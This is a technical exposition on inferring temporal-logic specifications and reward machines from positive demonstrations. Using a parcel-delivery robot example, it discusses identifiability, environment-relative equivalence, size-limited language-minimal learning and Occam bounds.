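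This argument fails under a size limit because a conjunction is longer than its parts. With a limit of two nodes, F d and G ¬w are both in the class and both fit the parcel runs. Their conjunction has five nodes, and no two-node formula is equivalent to it, because a two-node tree can contain only one proposition. The learner must choose between a formula that allows wet floors and one that allows the robot to do nothing. Raising the limit does not solve the problem in general, since the conjunction of two n-node formulas has 2n + 1 nodes and often has no shorter equivalent.

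The learner could return the conjunction of every consistent formula within the limit, even if the conjunction itself exceeds the limit. Lange and colleagues describe a learner of this kind for classes in which each string belongs to only finitely many languages. The conjunction still never accepts a failure if the target is within the limit. But N formulas can form up to 2ᴺ different conjunctions, so for a thousand formulas the same bound rises from about 100 demonstrations to about 7,000.

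The conjunction also includes every rule that the demonstrations never triggered, such as G(w → F d) and G(w → ¬F d), which together are equivalent to G ¬w. If the real rule is that the robot must leave a wet floor at once, G(w → X ¬w), the conjunction wrongly forbids wet floors altogether. The bound allows this error if the demonstrator rarely enters a wet floor, because it covers only mistakes on runs like those demonstrated. It therefore doesn't apply to a robot that later has to cross a wet floor.

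### "Infinitely often" and finite recordings

Some systems have no natural end. A robot that makes deliveries all year might have the specification G F d over infinite traces, which means that it delivers infinitely often. Any recording of the robot is finite, so it cannot show whether the robot satisfies this formula. Whatever the recording contains, the robot could afterward deliver at every step, which would satisfy G F d, or never deliver again, which would violate it.

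Other formulas can be either confirmed or refuted by a recording, but not both. A recording with a delivery confirms F d, which no recording can refute, while G ¬w can only be refuted, by a recording with a wet floor.

More recordings of G F d do not help a learner identify the formula, even in the limit. Every finite trace is the beginning of some infinite run that satisfies G F d and of another that satisfies its negation, F G ¬d, in which deliveries eventually stop for good. The same endless list of recordings is therefore complete for both formulas, and no learner can use it to tell them apart.

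Treating the recordings as complete LTLf traces does not solve the problem, because whether G F d holds then depends on when the recording stopped. A bounded requirement, such as a delivery in every hundred consecutive steps, is easier to test because a long enough gap without a delivery refutes it. But it is stricter than G F d, and a learner cannot derive the right bound from "infinitely often".

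An example can be an infinite trace if it repeats, because it then has a finite description. For instance, the trace that alternates {p} and {d} forever satisfies G F d. Ten Cate and colleagues show that finitely many labelled infinite traces can identify any formula built from propositions with X, ∧ and ∨, relative to the other formulas of that kind, but that this fails for formulas built with F and ∧. To know that a recorded run can repeat forever, the learner needs to know that the system has returned to an earlier state, and it may not be able to tell this from the recorded propositions.

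## Specifications that an environment cannot tell apart

Demonstrators may choose to leave out acceptable runs, but other runs are missing because the environment makes them impossible. We can describe an environment E as a finite set of states, each labelled with the propositions true in it, together with the moves between states that the robot's actions allow. A run passes through a series of states, and its trace is the series of their labels. A trace is feasible in E if some sequence of actions can produce it, and L(E) is the set of all feasible traces.

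### Three ways for formulas to agree

Two formulas can agree in three senses, each looser than the one before:

- They have the same language, so they agree on every trace, feasible or not.
- They agree on every feasible trace, though they may differ on others. This is environment-relative equivalence.
- A given demonstrator would produce the same runs in this environment with either formula in mind. We can call this demonstrator equivalence.

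Formulas with the same language agree on the feasible traces. If two formulas agree on the feasible traces, the same feasible runs succeed under both, so the demonstrator has no reason to act differently under one than under the other. This conclusion assumes that the formula affects the demonstrator only by determining which feasible runs succeed.

Roy and Huang define environment-relative equivalence by the condition

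L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

The symbol △ denotes the symmetric difference, here the set of traces that satisfy exactly one of the two formulas. The condition therefore requires that every feasible trace satisfy both φ and ψ or neither.

So experience in E can identify a task only up to this relation. Even if a teacher labelled every feasible trace as a success or a failure, which is far more information than any demonstrator supplies, two equivalent formulas would both fit all the labels. Roy and Huang therefore guarantee only that their learner, which asks a teacher to label runs, will find a formula equivalent to the target relative to the environment.

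Their example is Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. The proposition p holds while the passenger is in the taxi, and g holds once the passenger has been delivered. The formulas F g and F(p ∧ F g) differ on the trace ({g}), but they agree on every feasible trace, because the taxi must pick up the passenger before delivering them. In another of their environments, an office where the robot always starts from the same unlabelled square, any formula that requires it to start on a labelled square is equivalent to false.

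Such pairs are common. In an average run in these environments, Roy and Huang's learner discarded about 300 candidate specifications because they were equivalent to its current guess, compared with 12 to 20 when any trace was allowed.

Probabilities do not distinguish equivalent formulas either. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score each specification by how well it explains the demonstrations, and weight each trace by the probability of its sequence of environment moves. An infeasible trace has weight zero. Two formulas that differ only on infeasible traces therefore explain any set of demonstrations equally well, and only a prior preference can decide between them.

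### Searching for a run that separates two formulas

A program can decide whether two formulas are equivalent relative to an environment by looking for a feasible trace that satisfies one but not the other. Roy and Huang's method follows the environment step by step and tracks what each formula still requires of the rest of the run. For example, F d remains F d until a delivery, when it becomes true. F(p ∧ F d) remains unchanged until a pickup, when it becomes F d because only a delivery is still needed.

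The search explores triples of an environment state and the two remaining requirements, one for each formula. If the formulas would give different verdicts on a run that stopped at the current triple, the search returns the run that led there. If the two requirements are identical, no continuation can separate the formulas, so the search drops that branch. There are finitely many triples, so the search can run to completion, and if it finds no disagreement, the formulas are equivalent.

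To try this on the parcel robot, we need an environment. Suppose that the building has no wet floors, that the robot carries one parcel at a time, and that picking up and delivering always take separate steps. The robot then has four possible states:

| State | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| empty-handed | ∅ | empty-handed, picking up |
| picking up | {p} | carrying, delivering |
| carrying | ∅ | carrying, delivering |
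| delivering | {d} | empty-handed, picking up |

A run starts either empty-handed or with a pickup, so all three of the original demonstrations are feasible.

To compare F d and F(p ∧ F d), the search first considers runs that start with the robot empty-handed. Neither requirement has changed, and both formulas would be false if the run stopped here. Waiting leads back to this starting triple. If the robot picks up a parcel, F(p ∧ F d) becomes F d. The other formula is still F d, so the requirements are identical and the search drops the branch. Runs that start with a pickup lead to the same triple as that branch. Nothing else remains to explore, so the formulas are equivalent in this building.

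Now suppose the robot can also start in the state "carrying", with a parcel already on board. If it delivers that parcel at the next step, it satisfies F d, but F(p ∧ F d) still requires a pickup and another delivery. The search returns the trace (∅, {d}), which satisfies only F d. The building and the robot's actions have not changed, so whether the two formulas are equivalent can depend on the starting conditions alone.

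Without that extra starting state, the eight parcel formulas fall into five classes. G ¬w is equivalent to true because the floors are dry. F d, F(p ∧ F d) and the intended formula are equivalent. The remaining three formulas are each in a separate class.

The environment also changes which formulas count as stricter. The success that ruled out ¬d U p earlier, ({d}, {p}, {d}, {p}), is not feasible here because the robot would have to start with a delivery. Every feasible success has a pickup before its first delivery and so satisfies ¬d U p. In this building, ¬d U p is therefore a weaker requirement than the intended formula. The feasible success ({p}, {d}, {p}) rules out G(p → F d) and G(d → ¬X true). After seeing it, a learner that follows the subset principle is left with the class of the intended formula, and any formula in that class suffices.

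The search has to be complete for this to work. As Roy and Huang point out, finding no disagreement in a sample of random runs doesn't prove that there is none. They tested 135 wrongly learned formulas in their environments with up to 300 random runs each, and found a disagreement for only 21. Counterexamples can also be long, and some false statements about a target had none shorter than 14 steps. In the worst case, the number of triples grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas, although the search usually needs only a small part of them.

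### When the demonstrator avoids the revealing run

The demonstrator may have no reason to produce a run that would distinguish two formulas, even if that run is feasible. Suppose another building has three corridors from the shelf to the delivery door. The first is dry and takes three steps, the second has a wet floor and takes five, and the third is dry and takes eight. The demonstrator always chooses the quickest run that succeeds.

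The demonstrator takes the three-step corridor whether the task is F d or F d ∧ G ¬w, because the quickest corridor happens to be dry. The two formulas are therefore demonstrator equivalent, but they are not equivalent relative to the building, because a delivery through the wet corridor satisfies only F d. A teacher could settle which formula is the task by labelling that one run, but no number of quick demonstrations would settle it.

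Whether two formulas are demonstrator equivalent depends on how the demonstrator chooses routes. Someone who wants F d and sometimes wanders will eventually deliver a parcel through the wet corridor, and that success rules out F d ∧ G ¬w. So a less efficient demonstrator can be more informative. If the wandering demonstrator never delivers through the wet corridor, the learner has some statistical evidence of a rule against wet floors, provided it has a rough estimate of how much the demonstrator wanders.

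### How much a reward machine learner can recover

The most detailed results on what a demonstrator's behavior can identify concern reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks the events of a run and outputs rewards along the way. Its states record how much of the task the agent has completed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines reward machines with one state for success and another for unrecoverable failure. Reward machines are closely related to temporal formulas because every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton.

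Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* when a learner can work out a reward machine from behavior alone. The learner knows the environment and its labels, but sees neither the rewards nor the machine's current state, which they call a node. For every sequence of propositions the environment can produce, and every environment state that the sequence can lead to, the learner also knows the probability that the demonstrator takes each action.

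The demonstrator in this model maximises the total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It therefore has some probability of taking any action, unlike the demonstrator who always took the shortest corridor, and every feasible history eventually appears.

Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal demonstrators act identically after every feasible history. A learner can at best find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, and their algorithm does this. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led the machine to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and uses a solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes. It then computes rewards that would make the observed behavior optimal.

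There are infinitely many histories, but the learner needs only those up to a certain length. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes, histories of length |S|·u² are enough. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the learned machine fits all histories up to this length but fails on longer ones. Then there are two histories after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state, although the learned machine is in the same node after both.
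2. Run the true machine and the learned machine side by side along the first history. At each step, record the environment state and the node of each machine. There are at most |S|·u² such combinations.
3. If the history is longer than that, some combination occurs twice. Cutting out the part in between gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Repeat until the history is within the limit, and do the same for the second one.
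4. The two shortened histories show the same conflict, and the learner has already seen them. So the learned machine could not have fitted all the short histories, which contradicts the assumption.

These combinations serve the same purpose as the triples in the search for a separating trace, but they contain machine nodes instead of the formulas' remaining requirements.

In practice, histories much shorter than the bound can be enough. One of Shehab and colleagues' tasks is to patrol four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 squares. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 256 steps. Histories of six steps left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. How much a learner must see also depends on the layout, even when the task stays the same. With a hallway between the rooms, it took longer histories to reach each node, and the learner used histories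 of nine steps, although the grid had only nine squares.

The paper's block-stacking task is a more worrying case. A robot must build one stack and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. It receives a constant reward forever if it succeeds, but only a small immediate reward and then nothing if it passes through the forbidden arrangement. Once either has happened, no action affects future rewards, so the robot moves at random, and its behavior after success is identical to its behavior after permanent failure. The true machine has four nodes, but the solver found one with three that fitted the behavior on histories of eight steps. With four nodes allowed, more than a thousand machines fitted.

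This learner has much more information than a collection of successful runs provides. Shehab and colleagues also treat the case where the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations and must estimate the action probabilities from them, so chance differences can look like real ones. Their method therefore counts two histories as different only when the statistical evidence is strong, and the solver satisfies as many of the resulting constraints as possible instead of all of them.

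The follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes the labels as well. The learner sees only which states the robot visits and must work out which of them matter to the task. Histories of length |S|·u² are again sufficient. But the learner now has to recover the machine and the labels together, and it cannot distinguish between machine-and-label pairs that lead to the same behavior. It may therefore settle on propositions that differ in meaning from the demonstrator's.

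### When the ambiguity starts to matter

Choosing the wrong formula from an environment-equivalent pair does no harm if the robot works where the demonstrations took place, because every run it can produce there satisfies both formulas or neither. In the dry building with one parcel at a time, any plan that satisfies F d also satisfies the intended task, even though that task mentions pickups and wet floors too.

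Demonstrator equivalence offers less protection, because the ambiguity stays hidden only while both the environment and the way of choosing runs stay the same. In the building with three corridors, a robot that plans for F d and minimises the number of steps will copy the demonstrator exactly. But a planner that returns any run satisfying the formula may send the robot through the wet corridor, and so may one that minimises battery use instead of steps. A monitor that checked other robots against the learned formula would also approve deliveries through the wet corridor.

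A change in the environment can expose either kind of ambiguity. If a robot starts its shift with a parcel that someone else has loaded, it can satisfy F d by delivering that parcel, but to satisfy F(p ∧ F d) it must fetch another. Which changes matter depends on what the propositions mean. In Taxi, starting with the passenger already on board would not distinguish F g from F(p ∧ F g), because p is true whenever the passenger is in the taxi. Letting the passenger walk to the destination would distinguish them, because a passenger who never entered the taxi could satisfy F g but not F(p ∧ F g).

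The lava example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues has the same structure. The learned reward led the robot safely to a charger on the original grid, but not after they removed one charging tile. They use this to argue for learning formulas instead of rewards. But the formula "eventually reach a charger" would have fitted the same demonstrations and could also have led the robot through lava. In their experiment, the robot avoided lava because its programmers had supplied a rule against it in advance, and the robot learned only the rule about drying off before recharging. A formula transfers reliably to a new environment only if it includes the requirements that matter there.

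Researchers who learn numerical rewards call the corresponding problem partial identifiability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the feasible set as all the rewards compatible with the feedback. If the feedback is that a certain policy is optimal, this set always includes a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, much as the formula *true* fits every set of successes. Further feedback shrinks the set, since a reward must be compatible with all of it. Lazzati and Metelli then measure how much harm the remaining ambiguity can do in a particular use, such as planning in an environment with different dynamics. For each policy, they compute the largest loss under any reward in the set, and they choose the policy that minimizes it. This minimum can be zero for planning in the original environment and large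 for a new one, although the set of rewards is the same. With formulas, the harm is easier to state but less gradual, because a run either satisfies the intended formula or violates it.

### Demonstrations from several environments

If a change of environment exposes the ambiguity, a teacher can make such changes on purpose before the robot is deployed. With labelled runs from environments E₁ to Eₖ, two formulas remain indistinguishable only if they agree on every trace that is feasible in at least one of them:

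(L(E₁) ∪ … ∪ L(Eₖ)) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

Each new environment can add traces to the union and so split existing classes, but it can never merge them. More runs from an old environment can only separate formulas that the environment could already separate.

Demonstrations from several environments can similarly distinguish tasks that produce the same demonstrations in one environment. If the teacher closes the short corridor, a demonstrator who wants F d takes the wet corridor, since it is now the quickest, while one who wants F d ∧ G ¬w takes the eight-step corridor.

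A single delivery through the wet corridor violates F d ∧ G ¬w and rules it out. A delivery through the long corridor satisfies both formulas, so it rules out neither. If the true task is F d ∧ G ¬w, further successes from any number of buildings will also fit F d. The learner can then reject F d only by asking why someone in a hurry would take eight steps when five were enough, which requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses.

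If the teacher also closes the long corridor, a demonstrator who must avoid wet floors cannot deliver at all. The demonstrator's refusal to set out would be strong evidence of the rule, but a data set of successful runs would not include it.

Choosing the right environments matters more than having many. For example, closing only the long corridor would leave the demonstrations for both tasks unchanged. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study this choice for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, where each piece of feedback excludes some combinations of weights. They show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several rewards possible, because its dynamics limit which runs can be compared. Their method first picks the environments that together exclude the most combinations,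 then the feedback to request in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better behavior in new environments than a method that spread its requests evenly. A teacher could likewise look for the building in which the remaining candidate formulas predict the most varied demonstrations.

Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with judgments about which of two runs is better. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons did, since each one implies that the demonstrator preferred the chosen actions to all the alternatives. Comparisons narrowed it down more when feedback was unlimited, because a person can compare any two runs, including ones that no good demonstrator would produce, such as a delivery through the wet corridor while the short one is open.

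Some pairs of formulas cannot be told apart in any available environment. F(p ∧ F d) and F(p ∧ X F d) differ only if a pickup and a delivery happen in the same step and no delivery follows. If the shelf is at least one step away from the door in every building, no run will separate the two formulas, and the choice between them won't matter in those buildings. It will matter if someone later installs a shelf beside the door, and the learner will have made that choice solely by its tie-breaking rule.

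Other pairs are indistinguishable only because of how the demonstrator behaves. One such pair is F d and F d ∧ G(d → ¬X true), which adds that nothing may follow a delivery. In every possible building, the quickest run that satisfies F d ends at its first delivery, so it also satisfies the stricter formula. A demonstrator who always takes the quickest run will therefore never separate the two. A robot that learned the stricter formula would not make a second delivery, or even drive back to its charger. In almost any building, the demonstrator could separate the formulas just by recording one more step after the parcel arrives.

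## Choosing the strictest formula within a size limit

A formula is language-minimal for a given size limit if it fits all the demonstrations and no stricter formula within the limit also fits them. A program can apply the subset principle by choosing such a formula. The limit leaves finitely many candidates, so the program can keep moving to a stricter formula that fits until none remains.

Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko introduced this rule for finite automata at a 2018 conference, in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019). They changed Gold's problem so that the learner considers only automata with at most a chosen number of states, and prefers one automaton to another if its language lies inside the other's. With both changes, the target is identifiable in the limit, as in any finite class, provided the cap is high enough to include it. Roy and colleagues applied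 the rule to LTLf, capping the number of distinct subformulas. Neider and Roy compare a dozen approaches to learning temporal formulas and list only this one as guaranteeing a language-minimal result.

### How the size limit decides the answer

Without a size limit, the strictest formula that fits accepts the demonstrations and nothing else. For the parcel task, a formula that lists the three runs takes 85 syntax-tree nodes, so with a limit of 85 or more, the rule returns this formula or an equivalent one. Such a formula rejects (∅, ∅, ∅, {p}, {d}), in which the robot does the job correctly but starts one step later than in any demonstration.

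*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives three reasons for a size limit when learning from both positive and negative examples: it keeps the formula short, reduces overfitting and ensures that the search ends. When all the demonstrations are successful, the limit also largely determines which formula the learner returns.

To see how, take a limit of two syntax-tree nodes, and let the grammar have no constants and allow negation only on propositions. Ten formulas then fit the parcel runs:

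- ¬w and ¬d, which concern only the first step
- X ¬w and X ¬d, which concern only the second
- F p, F d, F ¬p, F ¬d and F ¬w
- G ¬w

Seven of the ten formulas are language-minimal. The exceptions are ¬w and F ¬w, which are weaker than G ¬w, and F ¬d, which is weaker than ¬d. No two of the seven are comparable in strictness, so the rule cannot choose among them. F d, which requires a delivery, ranks no higher than F ¬p, which requires only that the robot is not picking anything up at some step. An idle robot satisfies five of the seven.

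A limit of three nodes allows G F d, which requires the last step to be a delivery. All three demonstrations end with a delivery, so G F d fits them. It is also stricter than F d, so F d is no longer language-minimal. The rule thus makes ending with a delivery a requirement because the recordings stop there.

The intended formula, F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w, has eight nodes, and so does the stricter G(¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F p, which fits the same three runs. Any limit that allows the intended formula therefore also allows the stricter one, so the intended formula is never language-minimal for these demonstrations.

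### A search that generates its own counterexamples

Roy and colleagues find a language-minimal formula with a loop that generates negative examples as it goes. The program keeps a current formula, which starts as true, along with a list of generated traces and a list of discarded formulas. Each round has these steps:

1. Ask a solver for a formula within the limit that is true of every demonstration, false of every generated trace, and not on the discard list. If there is none, stop and return the current formula.
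2. Compare the languages of this proposal and the current formula. The program converts both to automata and looks for a trace on which they disagree.
3. If the two are equivalent, discard the proposal.
4. If the proposal is stricter, generate a trace that satisfies the current formula and violates the proposal. Then make the proposal the current formula. The old one cannot return, because it is true of the new trace.
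5. In all other cases, the proposal accepts some trace that the current formula rejects. Generate such a trace, which rules out the proposal.

The method works because every generated trace violates the current formula and therefore any stricter one, so the traces can never exclude a stricter formula. The discard list cannot exclude one either, because it contains only formulas equivalent to the current one or to a weaker predecessor. The solver can therefore still find any stricter formula within the limit that fits the demonstrations. The loop must end because there are finitely many formulas within the limit.

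A run on the parcel example with a limit of two nodes could go as follows. The last column shows which of the ten formulas the solver may still propose.

| Round | Current formula | Proposal | Generated trace | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | F d, stricter | ({p}) | F d, F ¬p, X ¬w, X ¬d |
| 2 | F d | F ¬p, not comparable | (∅) | F d, X ¬w, X ¬d |
| 3 | F d | X ¬w, not comparable | (∅, ∅) | F d |
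| 4 | F d | F d, equivalent | none | none |

In the fifth round the solver finds nothing, and the program returns F d. The first proposal had already settled this outcome. The trace ({p}) excluded six formulas, including G ¬w, F p and ¬d, which were all language-minimal. If the solver had started with G ¬w, the program would have returned that formula, because it only moves to stricter ones. The result therefore depends on the order in which the solver searches.

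The generated traces look like failed runs, but no one has labeled them as failures. The three in the table do violate the intended formula. Suppose the limit rises to three nodes and the solver proposes G F d. To rule out F d, the program needs a trace that contains a delivery but doesn't end with one, and it may generate ({p, d}, ∅). In this run the robot picks up and delivers the parcel in a single step and then stands still on a dry floor. The intended formula accepts this run, but the program adds it to the negative examples because F d accepts it and G F d rejects it. Such traces guide the search but are not evidence of what the demonstrator wants. If the demonstrator later showed this run, the program would have to delete it from the negative examples and search again.

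Roy and colleagues also describe a faster, "semi-symbolic" version, in which the solver searches for a proposal together with a trace that satisfies the current formula and violates the proposal. Equivalent and weaker formulas have no such trace, so the solver never proposes them, and the program has to generate counterexamples only for proposals that are not comparable with the current formula. But the solver needs a maximum length for the trace. To guarantee a language-minimal result under a limit of n subformulas, Roy and colleagues use a maximum of 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, which is a 617-digit number for n = 10.

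Roy and colleagues set the maximum trace length to eight steps instead. The solver can then fail to find a stricter formula that differs from the current one only on longer traces, so the program may stop too early. They acknowledge that this version no longer solves the problem they posed, but consider its formulas good enough in practice.

### A test on twelve common patterns

To test both versions, Roy and colleagues took 12 formulas based on common patterns in software requirements, such as "a never happens after b". For each formula they generated 10,000 satisfying traces of ten steps. They set the limit at ten distinct subformulas and the timeout at 1,000 seconds. The program started at size one and increased the size by one at a time. It began without any demonstrations and added one only when a proposed formula rejected it, so that the solver would not have to handle all 10,000 at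 once.

The semi-symbolic version learned a formula at least as strict as the true one in 5 of the 12 cases, and the counterexample-guided version did so in 3. The semi-symbolic version was nearly three times as fast on average.

These scores are hard to interpret. A formula that is much too strict counts as a success, so there may be fewer exact recoveries than successes. A language-minimal formula can also be incomparable with the true one, as G ¬w is with F d, and it then counts as a miss even though the search worked as designed. The search could not have found two of the twelve true formulas as written, because they have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas. The timeout may have hurt the counterexample-guided version in particular, since its guarantee holds only if the search finishes.

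In a second test, the researchers sorted 10,000 runs of a simulated drone into three clusters by similarity. One of the learned formulas was F glide → G glide, meaning that the drone either glides throughout or never glides. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022), a short overview of this work, reports that the clusters were not separable and that the formulas learned from them described the whole data set. The rule allows this because it compares a formula only with other formulas that fit the same runs, and doesn't check whether the formula is false of any of the drone's other behaviour.

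### A fragment with a single strictest answer

In 2020, Rüdiger Ehlers, Ivan Gavran and Daniel Neider removed the ties by restricting the language to properties that both LTL and a second temporal logic, ACTL, can express. Gavran (2022), who describes the method in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, writes that these include the vast majority of specifications in published case studies. The method's examples are infinite traces that end in a repeating loop.

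The method represents a specification as a collection of chains of states, each describing one way to fail. A run can stay at a state while its steps match that state's label, and can move to the next state when a step matches the link between them. The run fails if it can reach the last state of a chain and stay there forever. For G(p → F d), one chain of two states is enough. The run can stay at the first state for any number of steps, move to the second at a pickup without a delivery, and stay there as long as no delivery occurs.

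The limit applies to the length of each chain, not the number of chains. The learner can therefore combine every chain of up to n states that doesn't reject a demonstration. No other specification built from chains of up to n states can fit the demonstrations and be stricter. Any two specifications that fit can be merged by pooling their chains, so they are closed under intersection, whereas LTLf formulas under a size limit are not. Gavran also proves that raising n never makes the result weaker. Avellaneda and Petrenko's rule has neither property, since several incomparable automata can be language-minimal under the same size limit.

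Gavran reports a test on ten requirements for an industrial on-chip bus, with 50,000 randomly generated traces for each. Given the right chain length, the learner recovered all ten, in 1.2 seconds or less on average. One requirement needs chains of three states, and with a limit of two the learner returned a formula that was too weak. Too high a limit can also make the learner time out, as it did after ten minutes when allowed three states for a requirement that needs only two. Gavran leaves open how to choose the length from the examples.

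The method also needs many varied examples. With only a few hundred traces, so many chains still fit that the learned specifications were often very large or the program ran out of time. Random traces soon eliminate the chains that fit by accident, but human demonstrations may never do so. If no demonstration includes a wet floor, the learner will forbid wet floors, just like a learner that returns the conjunction of every consistent formula.

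### Counting the accepted traces

Incomparable languages can also be ranked by a number. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) ranks automata with at most n states by how many traces of at most 2n − 2 steps they accept. Any two such automata with different languages disagree on at least one of these traces, so if one automaton's language is strictly contained in the other's, it accepts fewer of them. An automaton with the lowest count among those that fit the demonstrations is therefore always language-minimal.

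Counting also improves the theoretical bound on the search. For automata, Roy and colleagues had already stopped using generated traces by having the solver search directly for an automaton with a strictly smaller language. On 28 sets of examples, this took about a seventh as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, but about the same time. The best known bound on the number of rounds is still exponential in n. When there is a count to minimise, a program can instead use binary search, which halves the range of possible counts with each call to the solver. The number of calls then grows only polynomially. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether any fitting automaton has a count of at most k is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for finding the minimum is unlikely. Finding some language-minimal automaton could still be easier.

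Despite its better bound, Bordais and Neider's program for minimising the count was clearly outperformed by the method of Roy and colleagues, which needed at most about 20 rounds on the same examples, far below its exponential bound. Counting was more useful for finding a starting point. Bordais and Neider ran a quick random search for an automaton with a low count, then used the older method from there. This combination was significantly faster on three of ten slow problems.

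Counting the traces each formula accepts settles many ties, but it may settle them badly. Of the 4,680 possible parcel traces of up to four steps, G ¬w accepts 340 and F d accepts 4,340. G ¬w has the lowest count of the seven language-minimal formulas with at most two nodes, so a learner that minimised the count would choose a specification that the robot can satisfy by standing still. Each accepted trace adds one to the count, however easy or hard it is for the robot to produce.

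### Tightness for real-valued signals

Robots also record quantities such as speed and position. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles these by replacing atomic propositions with inequalities and adding time limits to the operators. For example, a formula might require speed to stay below 1.5 metres per second for the first ten seconds. If the fastest demonstration reached 1.2 metres per second, bounds of 1.5 and 50 would both fit. The equivalent of choosing the strictest formula is choosing thresholds that fit the data closely.

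Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, have the user supply a template, an STL formula with some thresholds and time limits left blank. The template acts as a size limit, since it prevents the formula from simply reproducing each recorded run. Their program fills in the blanks using only positive examples, choosing values that maximise a measure of tightness. This measure favours formulas that the demonstrations satisfy by a small margin. It is also smooth, so the program can use its gradient to find better values. Jha and colleagues report that this made the search 30 to 100 times faster than the best gradient-free methods. They also describe a way to build the formula's structure from simpler parts.

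A template can be too coarse to express what the runs have in common. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) reports a trial of TeLEx on 20 paths through a corridor with an obstacle, ten passing on each side. One template bounded both coordinates over the whole run, which draws a box around all the paths. The tightest box that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains the space between them, so it permits a collision.

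Another template allowed two boxes, one for the early part of the run and one for the rest, and the program chose when to switch. None of the 20 paths satisfied the resulting formula. In the solver-based searches, by contrast, each proposed formula must fit every demonstration.

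## Choosing the shortest formula, and trading length against strictness

When a learner searches for the strictest formula, the size limit only stops it from returning a formula that lists the demonstrations. Many learners instead return the shortest formula consistent with the examples. If the examples are all successes, that formula is `true`, so these learners normally require negative examples too.

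### The case for short formulas

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, give two reasons for preferring the shortest formula. People find short formulas easier to understand, and a formula that spells out every difference between the positive and negative examples overfits them. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, add that simpler models tend to generalize better.

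Choosing the shortest formula works well when the learner receives a counterexample to each wrong proposal. Camacho and McIlraith tested a learner that proposes the shortest formula fitting the examples so far. A program that knew the target checked each proposal and, if it was wrong, returned a trace that satisfied only one of the two formulas. The learner identified each of six small targets, such as p U q and X(p ∧ q), from 5 to 11 examples. It needed 46 examples in total, 27 of them negative.

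### The Occam bound

Anselm Blumer and colleagues gave the preference for simple hypotheses a mathematical basis in *Occam's Razor* (1987). Suppose that someone draws traces independently from a fixed probability distribution and labels each one correctly. Let H be a finite class of formulas that contains the target. The proof follows the earlier calculation for formulas that reject too many successes, except that wrongly accepted failures now count as errors too. A formula that misclassifies more than a share ε of the traces agrees with the label of one random trace with a probability of less than 1 − ε. The chance that any such formula in H agrees with all m labels is therefore at most δ once

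m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Given that many traces, any consistent formula the learner picks from H has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a class of about 3.94 million formulas and ε = δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 15.19 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 363.7, so 364 labelled traces are enough. Three propositions and the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨, → and U already give a class of roughly this size, with 3,917,427 formulas of up to eight syntax-tree nodes if each ¬ counts as a node.

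With a limit of five nodes there are only 5,811 formulas, and 234 traces are enough for the guarantee. Limiting length helps only because it leaves few formulas. The proof depends on their number, so any 5,811 formulas chosen before seeing the data would give the same guarantee, however long they were.

When every label is positive, a formula can agree with all of them and still have a large error, because the data contain no failures that it could wrongly accept. In the parcel task, every success satisfies F d, so F d is certain to fit the next demonstration however many failures it accepts. When the bound is applied to successes alone, it limits only the share of successes that the learned formula rejects, so even `true` satisfies it, because `true` rejects nothing.

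### Ties, vocabulary and the shortest formula

Even with negative examples, the bound guarantees only that the learned formula is mostly right about traces from one distribution, not that it is the intended formula. Neider and Gavran note that several inequivalent formulas can tie for shortest, and their method has no criterion for choosing among them. Users can query it for more formulas consistent with the examples.

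Adding one failure to the parcel example produces a tie for the shortest formula. The three demonstrations are the positive examples, and the idle run (∅, ∅, ∅) is the negative one. The grammar has no constants and allows negation only on propositions. No one-node formula separates the demonstrations from the idle run, but two formulas with two nodes do. F p requires a pickup, and F d requires a delivery.

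More failures can break the tie without leading to the intended formula. The three runs ({p}, ∅), ({d}, ∅) and ({p}, {w}, {d}, {p}) were enough to single out the intended formula from the original list of eight. If we label them as failures and search the whole grammar, no formula of one or two nodes fits. The only three-node formula that fits, up to equivalence, is G F d, which requires the run to end with a delivery. All three successes end that way and none of the failures does. The intended formula has eight nodes, so the search stops before reaching it. A robot that followed G F d could drive through any amount of water and would have to stop as soon as it delivered its last parcel.

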